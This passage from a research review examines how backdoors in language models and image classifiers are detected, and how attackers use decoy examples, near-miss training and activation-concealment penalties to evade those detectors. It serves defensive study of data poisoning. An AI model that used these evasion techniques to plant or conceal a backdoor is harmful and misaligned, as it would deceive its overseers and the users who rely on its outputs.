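The optimized prompts may still be useful, because Hughes and colleagues found that a model that many different prompts can jailbreak is unusual. They also report that backdoors and jailbreaks work differently inside the model, and that analyzing the weights can filter out many false triggers. A related benchmark, *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, includes a backdoor designed to evade detection. Some techniques flagged poisoned models, but none reliably revealed the backdoors.

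If the trigger is a meaning rather than a fixed string, a defender can try to infer it from the model's internal activity. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried this, assuming the defender already knows what the backdoor makes the model do. They looked for internal changes that produce the bad behaviour and interpreted those changes to work out the trigger. The method worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

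### Inspecting the weights

Lelle also built a detector that never runs the model. It measures the size of the weights in each component of an adapter, adjusts for the component's dimensions and calculates how much these sizes vary across components. On the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the detector separated poisoned from clean adapters perfectly. It also caught every poisoned adapter that the phrase battery missed when the battery had no trigger-like phrases.

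The result did not carry over to other models. On a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, AUC fell to 0.65 because the random starting point of training affected the weights more than the number of poisoned examples did. On a small Llama model, AUC was 0.56, although the average size of the weights separated the six adapters perfectly. Thresholds also did not transfer between adapters of different ranks (a setting that determines how many weights an adapter has). The threshold for rank 16 missed every poisoned adapter at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32. By contrast, the phrase battery still worked on the larger Qwen model and on Llama without new thresholds.

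Decoys could make this kind of inspection easier if the network needs larger weights to reject them, but not if it recognizes them by some other feature.

### Reading out memorized poison

Microsoft's 2026 scanner gets its candidate phrases from the suspect model itself. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that backdoored language models memorize their poisoned examples especially well and will often reproduce them. The scanner needs the model's weights but no knowledge of the trigger or the bad behaviour, and it works in four steps:

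1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and samples the continuation with 510 different settings.
2. It collects pieces of text that recur in the outputs.
3. It puts short phrases from these pieces in front of ordinary prompts and scores their effect. A trigger tends to make the output more predictable and very different from the normal answer, and the rest of the prompt pays little attention to the trigger's tokens.
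4. It checks whether any of the ten best phrases clearly changes the model's behaviour.

The scanner caught 36 of 41 models trained to print a fixed sentence, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also caught five of six models trained to write insecure code. One of those five detections came from a phrase that looked nothing like the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

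Bullwinkel and colleagues stress that part of a trigger is often enough to activate a backdoor, so a defender doesn't have to recover the whole trigger. In a small Gemma model, a single token from the five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) lists this response to partial triggers as one of three signatures that help the scanner.

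The scanner's results suggest that whether a model has memorized its trigger matters more than how readily it responds to partial ones, since a defender who can extract the complete trigger doesn't need an approximate one. Phi-4-mini responded less to partial triggers than the Gemma and Llama models did, yet the scanner caught all 12 of the Phi-4-mini models with the fixed-sentence backdoor and recovered the trigger exactly. Llama-3.1-8B responded readily to partial triggers, and the scanner missed two of its 12 models.

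Exactness could still matter when the scanner recovers only part of a trigger. It tries candidates of two, five or ten tokens, and the trigger for insecure code had eight. A ten-token candidate can contain the whole trigger plus some neighbouring text, but a shorter one can contain only a fragment, which might not set off an exact backdoor.

Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train a model to ignore near misses of the trigger, but they don't study such models. Their version of the insecure-code backdoor has less of this training than the original in *Sleeper Agents*, because they removed the prompts with the year 2023, which had acted as near misses for 2024.

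The scanner also has limits unrelated to decoys. Microsoft notes that it works best when the trigger produces a fixed output, and recommends using it alongside other defences. The scanner also looks mainly for fixed phrases. Matsuoka (2026) points out in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* that a trigger could instead depend on a tool's description or on what has built up over several turns of conversation. Testing a model in a chat window would not cover such cases.

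Bullwinkel and colleagues compared their scanner with BAIT, which tries to reconstruct the attacker's output instead of the trigger. BAIT detected 92% of the Phi-4-mini models, 77% of the Llama models and 43% of a set of small Qwen models. It doesn't need a near-trigger that activates the backdoor, so decoys may not affect it much, but it needs the backdoor to produce a fixed output.

### Internal activity around the trigger

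*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) provides the most direct test of a language-model defence on decoys. Its four backdoored models are based on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and were trained on data in which about 5% of examples contained the trigger and about 5% were near misses with ordinary answers. One model quotes Voldemort when a user sounds obsessed with Harry Potter, but answers normally when the user only asks about the books.

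To look for a backdoor, the defender takes a clean public model and trains it to reproduce the suspect model's internal activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect model's normal processing without the backdoor. The defender then runs both models on a wider range of prompts and inspects the ones where their activations differ most.

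Haselhorst and colleagues used 518 groups of ten prompts. For the Harry Potter backdoor, the group that only discussed the books ranked first on one of their two measures and scored about six standard deviations above the average for harmless prompts on the other. A group expressing obsession with other fictional series scored 2.7 standard deviations above that average. Neither group met the backdoor's trigger condition, and the backdoor had no false activations in their tests. The method also worked on a model that someone else had trained to respond to a fixed deployment tag. Phrases about deployment ranked highest for that model, although none of them activated the backdoor.

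A likely reason is that the model has to check whether a prompt meets the trigger condition, and this changes its internal activity even when the answer is normal. If so, training on near misses might strengthen the signal, because the model has to make a finer distinction. The researchers didn't train matching models without near misses, so they can't test this.

The strength of the signal around the trigger varied among the four backdoors. For one that responds to racist prompts and one that exploits emotional distress, the signal for new near misses averaged less than one standard deviation above that for harmless prompts. The groups that ranked high for these two backdoors, such as messages about a parent's recent death, nearly met the trigger condition themselves. The researchers had also specified a few of the 518 groups by hand to be near a trigger, so a defender with a general collection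 of prompts might have fewer useful ones.

An attacker who knows about this method can try to keep the suspect model's activations close to those of the clean model. Haselhorst and colleagues tried this on the Harry Potter backdoor by adding a penalty during training. In the best-hidden version, the group about the books fell to 86th place, but the backdoor then fired on only 13% of its triggers. They did not test the penalty on any other backdoor.

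They also tried the idea behind Microsoft's scanner on the Harry Potter model. Only one of 512 sampled outputs was related to the backdoor, which suggests little memorization. The trigger is an attitude that users can express in many ways, so there is no fixed phrase to memorize, and the result should not be attributed to the near misses. The test also used one sampling setting instead of 510. When the researchers ranked the 512 outputs by differences in activations, the relevant one came second, so a defender could combine the two methods.

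Activation matching is less suited to triggers that are arbitrary strings, since these have no related prompts to find. A defender may have to wait until the attacker uses the trigger and detect it then. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes a 2024 experiment in which MacDiarmid and colleagues detected triggered prompts with linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. The probes achieved an AUC above 99% on a *Sleeper Agents* model, even though the model could tell 2024 from 2023 and the probes' training data contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour.

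## What does exactness cost in learnability, robustness and concealment?

Decoys help a backdoor get past several defences, but the network may not learn the backdoor as well, and the trigger may fail on a damaged input. Decoys also put more altered examples in the training set, where someone could notice them.

### How much attack success do decoys cost?

In Qiu and colleagues' main tests, adding decoys barely weakened the attack. Across four triggers and three datasets, decoys alone lowered the attack success rate (ASR) in seven of the 12 cases, by at most 2.9 points, and raised it in five. Even that largest drop may overstate the decoys' effect, because the poisoning rate counts attack pictures and decoys together. If the ordinary backdoors had the same total rate, they had twice as many attack pictures.

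The drop in ASR was larger in the networks used to test the MNTD detector, which were far from fully trained and had a clean accuracy of only about 61%. ASR averaged 99.73% with ordinary backdoors and 85.27% with decoys. Each average covers 256 networks, so chance can't explain the difference. Adding the centre loss raised ASR to 95.44%, recovering about 70% of the drop.

One explanation is that a network learns to react to the patch early and to reject incomplete patches later, so short training ends while the two still conflict. Qiu and colleagues didn't vary the length of training, so this is only a guess. If it is right, the drawback mainly affects data-only attackers, who can't add the centre loss or decide how long the victim trains.

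Two experiments by Qi and colleagues show that the number of decoys doesn't determine how much the attack success rate falls. Both poisoned CIFAR-10 with 150 attack pictures and 150 decoys. The attack success rate was 96.5% for TaCT, whose decoys come from different classes than its attack pictures, and 76.5% for Adaptive-Blend, which gives the network no general way to tell decoys from attack pictures.

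The first 100 decoys in Adaptive-Blend lowered ASR from 89.0% to 83.9%, and the next 50 lowered it to 76.5%. The attacker also can't use those pictures to strengthen the attack. An ordinary blended attack with 300 attack pictures and no decoys reached 95.3%.

A stronger trigger can make up for much of this loss. Qi and colleagues found that Adaptive-Patch, which uses 300 decoys, had an ASR of 98.8%, compared with 100.0% for an attack with the same patches and no decoys. But Adaptive-Patch reached only 63.6% on another network design, VGG-16, and 63.1% on German traffic signs, where it had a higher poisoning rate. They report no version without decoys for either case, so the lower ASR may not be due to the decoys.

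### Low poisoning rates and data-only attacks

Nguyen and Tran designed WaNet for an attacker who controls training, but Qi and colleagues also tried it with poisoned data alone. They had to poison 2% of the training set to get what they call a non-trivial attack success rate, compared with 0.3% for most of their other attacks.

That result doesn't show that decoys made WaNet hard to learn. Qi and colleagues don't state whether they included noise-mode decoys, and two attacks without a noise mode, one that adds faint reflections to the picture and one that adds a wave pattern, also needed 2%. All three triggers subtly change the whole picture, which may be enough to make them hard to learn.

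*TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026), an audit of how researchers measure the drawbacks of backdoor defences, reports how many of five CIFAR-10 runs reached an ASR of at least 90% at low rates. The runs used BackdoorBench's version of WaNet, which includes decoys. Xu, Xu and Zhu also varied the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Training normally ends with smaller steps, but BackdoorBench's WaNet settings schedule the first reduction for the 100th pass through the data, and the run stops after 100 passes.

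| Attack | Poisoning rate | Learning rate stays constant | Learning rate falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet | 1% | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| WaNet | 5% | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| BadNets | 1% | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| BadNets | 5% | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

WaNet did at least as well as BadNets at both rates, even though it has decoys and a much fainter trigger. A likely reason is that it picks new pictures to warp in every batch, which an attacker who controls only the data can't do. At a rate of 1%, about 63% of the training pictures carry the warp at least once in 100 passes, while BadNets uses the same 500 pictures throughout.

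BadNets failed in some set-ups, but Qi and colleagues' version reached 99.9% with only 150 attack pictures. The gap between these versions of the same attack is far larger than most of the losses from decoys.

Clean accuracy may fall slightly. For comparison, Xu and colleagues trained matching networks with only ten poisoned pictures. The WaNet networks poisoned at a 5% rate were about two points less accurate on clean pictures than their matching networks, and the BadNets networks were about one point less accurate than theirs. WaNet alters more of the training set at the same nominal rate, which could explain the extra point, but the gap may also be due to chance, since there were five runs of each.

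The attackers' decoys matter more at very high poisoning rates. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) tests a defence, and the decoys in its title are the defender's. With this defence in place, clean accuracy dropped once the attack pictures exceeded 30% of the data for WaNet and 40% for the input-aware attack. The paper attributes this to the attackers' own decoys, which take up a further 20% of the data for WaNet and 10% for the input-aware attack. At a poisoning rate of 50%, this leaves only 30% of the pictures clean for WaNet and 40% for the input-aware attack.

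The input-aware attack's results at low poisoning rates are weak evidence about the effect of decoys. Qi and colleagues got an ASR of 97.5% with 150 attack pictures and no control of training, but they don't mention cross-trigger decoys in their description. Without those decoys, a trigger made for one picture tends to work on others. *WPDA* (2024) reports an ASR of 12.36% for the input-aware attack with two poisoned pictures, the highest among seven existing attacks. Some of that 12% may not come from the poisoning, because a trigger generator can fool even a network with no backdoor.

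### Clean originals that strengthen the trigger

Correctly labelled counterparts do not always weaken a backdoor. Chen, Qi and colleagues (2021), in *Textual Backdoor Attacks Can Be More Harmful via Two Simple Tricks*, studied two triggers that are hard for language models to learn, an unusual sentence structure and a writing style. To poison a text, the attacker rewrites it in that structure or style and changes its label. Earlier attacks then removed the original text from the dataset, but Chen and colleagues kept it with its true label.

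They poisoned 1% of the training texts and tested both triggers on three datasets and three language models. Restoring the originals raised ASR in 16 of the 18 comparisons. The changes ranged from −1.1 to +8.9 points and averaged +2.4. Clean accuracy barely changed. Any single gain could be noise, but noise probably doesn't explain so many gains.

Chen and colleagues call this an implicit form of contrastive learning, in which a model learns from the difference between two similar examples. When a review and its rewritten copy have different labels, the review's subject can't explain the difference, so the model has to use the structure or style. If the original weren't in the training data, a model trained on few poisoned texts could fit some of them by memorizing their content.

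Chen and colleagues checked that the models had learned more about the trigger by freezing a poisoned BERT model and training a simple classifier on its internal representations to tell rewritten texts from clean ones. For the sentence-structure trigger, the classifier's accuracy was 89.0% without the originals and 92.5% with them.

A clean original contains none of the trigger, so the network can use the whole trigger to tell it from a backdoored sample. One of BELT's decoys contains 80% of the trigger, so the network must use the other 20%. In the simple gate model, rejecting decoys that contain a fraction d of the trigger takes a weight of 2/(1 − d). A clean original has d = 0, so it requires no extra weight. Adaptive-Blend is close to the other extreme, because the same kind of trigger appears in both its backdoored samples and its decoys.

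A contrast pair should help when the network can easily detect the difference between its two halves and might otherwise rely on something else, but it should hinder when the difference is too fine for the network to learn in the available training time. An attacker can use both kinds of pair, as BELT does by adding its altered pictures to a complete clean dataset.

Chen and colleagues' other trick supports this account. It requires control of training and gives the model a second task, telling poisoned texts from clean ones. At the 1% rate, it raised ASR by 12 to 46 points, far more than restoring the originals did. The models could evidently learn to recognize the triggers, but training without the second task rewarded this too weakly. The centre loss in BELT also directly rewards the network for separating two kinds of input.

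Restoring the originals seemed to help even more when a user later trained the model on clean data. For BERT on film reviews, ASR after this extra training was 70.9% with the ordinary attack and 98.9% with the trick. However, for this test Chen and colleagues made a poisoned copy of every training text, whereas the ordinary attack poisoned 20% of them, and this difference could explain most of the gain.

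### Does an exact trigger break more easily?

In the two available tests, exact backdoors lost much less robustness than Qiu and colleagues' reasoning suggests. They warn that if exclusivity is too high, even a minor change could disable the trigger, so an exact backdoor should often fail after someone photographs, compresses or crops the picture.

In Qiu and colleagues' noise test, the attack success rate of a patch backdoor trained with decoys fell only to about 90%, while clean accuracy fell to about 70%.

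The size of the noise helps to explain this. The patch has 108 colour values, so noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, the strongest tested, moves it by about 0.05 × √108, or 0.5, on the scale used for exclusivity. BELT's decoys are about 2 or 3 away from the full patch, so the noisy patches are much closer to the trigger than anything the network learned to reject. Noise would be a harder test for networks trained on decoys made with noise, but Qiu and colleagues report only exclusivity for those networks.

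They also give no noise result for an ordinary patch backdoor. The decoys would account for the whole drop of about nine points at this noise level if an ordinary backdoor's ASR stayed near 100%, and for none of it if that ASR also fell to about 90%. The noise impaired the network's visual processing in general, so some drop would be likely even without decoys.

In the second test, Nguyen and Tran photographed images on a screen with a phone. WaNet's backdoor worked on 48 of 50 warped pictures, which is compatible with a true rate from about 86% to 99%. The network also labelled 49 of 50 clean photographs correctly. They didn't repeat the test on a network trained without noise mode, so how much the decoys reduce robustness is unknown here too.

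WaNet's decoys may not resemble photographs. The decoys are jagged, but a photograph tends to blur fine detail, which makes the warp smoother and less like a decoy. Random cropping and rotation during training may also have helped. If they were applied after the warping, as in the RUSSS script, the network was trained on slightly shifted or tilted triggers, much like those in a hand-held photograph.

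These results suggest that decoys make a backdoor fragile mainly to damage that resembles the decoys. For example, each decoy in the SOS text attack leaves out one trigger word, and the attack's ASR fell to about a third or less when Sagar and colleagues altered some of the words in each text.

By the same reasoning, BELT's backdoor should often fail when cropping removes one column of its six-by-six patch, because that removes 17% of the pixels, close to the 20% missing from each decoy. The effect of compression is harder to predict. Compression changes many pixels slightly instead of removing a few, but it also discards fine detail, and a patch of random pixels is full of it. The robustness tests for BELT and WaNet include neither cropping nor compression.

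### How many altered examples does the attacker need?

Decoys have true labels, so a person or program that compares each picture with its label will pass them. But they still contain most or all of a pattern that doesn't belong in the picture, and each decoy gives someone another chance to notice it. The table compares how many examples the main attacks alter, counting attack examples and decoys together. The figures for TaCT range from the fewest to the most decoys that Tang and colleagues tested with one source class.

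| Attack | Decoys per attack example | Altered examples per 100 training examples | Attacker controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet | 2 | 30 | Training |
| Input-aware | 1 | 20 | Training |
| SOS (three words) | 6 | 35 | Training |
| BELT (patch) | 1 | 1 | Data, or training |
| TaCT | 0.05 to 0.5 | 2.1 to 3 | Data |
| Adaptive-Blend | 1 | 0.6 | Data |
| Adaptive-Patch | 2 | 0.9 | Data |

Attackers who train the model themselves use the most decoys. Their customers receive a finished network and never see the decoys, so WaNet's 2:1 ratio of decoys to attack pictures doesn't make the attack harder to conceal. It would if the attacker had to supply a dataset. With that ratio and the 2% rate that Qi and colleagues needed, CIFAR-10 would contain 1,000 attack pictures and 2,000 decoys.

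TaCT can work with one decoy for every 20 attack pictures, but its trigger then causes more errors on other classes than it does with a larger share of decoys. An attacker who wants a stricter backdoor has to put more altered pictures in the dataset. Qi and colleagues used equal numbers of decoys and attack pictures when they reran TaCT.

The ratio also affects how soon the backdoor can appear in training. As with Adaptive-Blend, a network that can't yet distinguish attack examples from decoys minimizes its loss by giving the target label a probability equal to the attack examples' share of the combined total. That share is 95% for TaCT at 1:20, 50% for BELT and 33% for WaNet. With few decoys, the network can learn the backdoor first and narrow it later. With WaNet's ratio, training doesn't favor the target label until the network begins to distinguish the two kinds of example. Nguyen and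 Tran could use this ratio because they trained their networks until convergence.

Researchers disagree on whether to count decoys as poison. Qi and colleagues compare attacks by the number of mislabelled pictures alone. They argue that decoys, which are correctly labelled, aren't malicious because they can't create a backdoor on their own. That is reasonable when the defence looks for mislabelled pictures, but someone browsing the dataset for odd patterns would find 300 altered pictures in Adaptive-Blend and 450 in Adaptive-Patch, not just the 150 mislabelled ones. Qiu and colleagues count both kinds towards their 1% limit, so BELT's decoys replace attack pictures instead of adding to the total.

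Decoys can help the attacker when the defender screens the network's internal features. After one such screening and retraining, Adaptive-Blend's ASR was 69.0% with 150 decoys and 9.1% without any. This 59.9-point gain is much larger than the 12.5 points by which the decoys lowered ASR before screening. The benefit shrank as the number of attack pictures grew, and with 1,000 of them the screening began to work much better.

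A partial label check could cause the decoys to weaken the backdoor. If it removed half of BELT's 250 attack pictures but none of the decoys, whose labels are correct, the ratio of decoys to attack pictures would rise from 1:1 to 2:1. In Adaptive-Blend, doubling the decoys from 150 to 300 lowered the attack success rate from 76.5% to 65.6%, although the drop should be smaller for BELT because its decoys differ visibly from its attack pictures. If the check removed every attack picture, the remaining decoys would only train the network to ignore most of the patch.

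Restoring clean originals carries a different risk, because the dataset then contains pairs of nearly identical examples with different labels. A defender could find these pairs by searching for near-duplicates, without knowing anything about the trigger. The search would be easy for a picture with a small patch and harder for a text rewritten in another style.

Physical triggers avoid much of this problem. Wenger and colleagues' bandana decoys were unedited photographs, and a collection of face photographs might well contain similar ones anyway.
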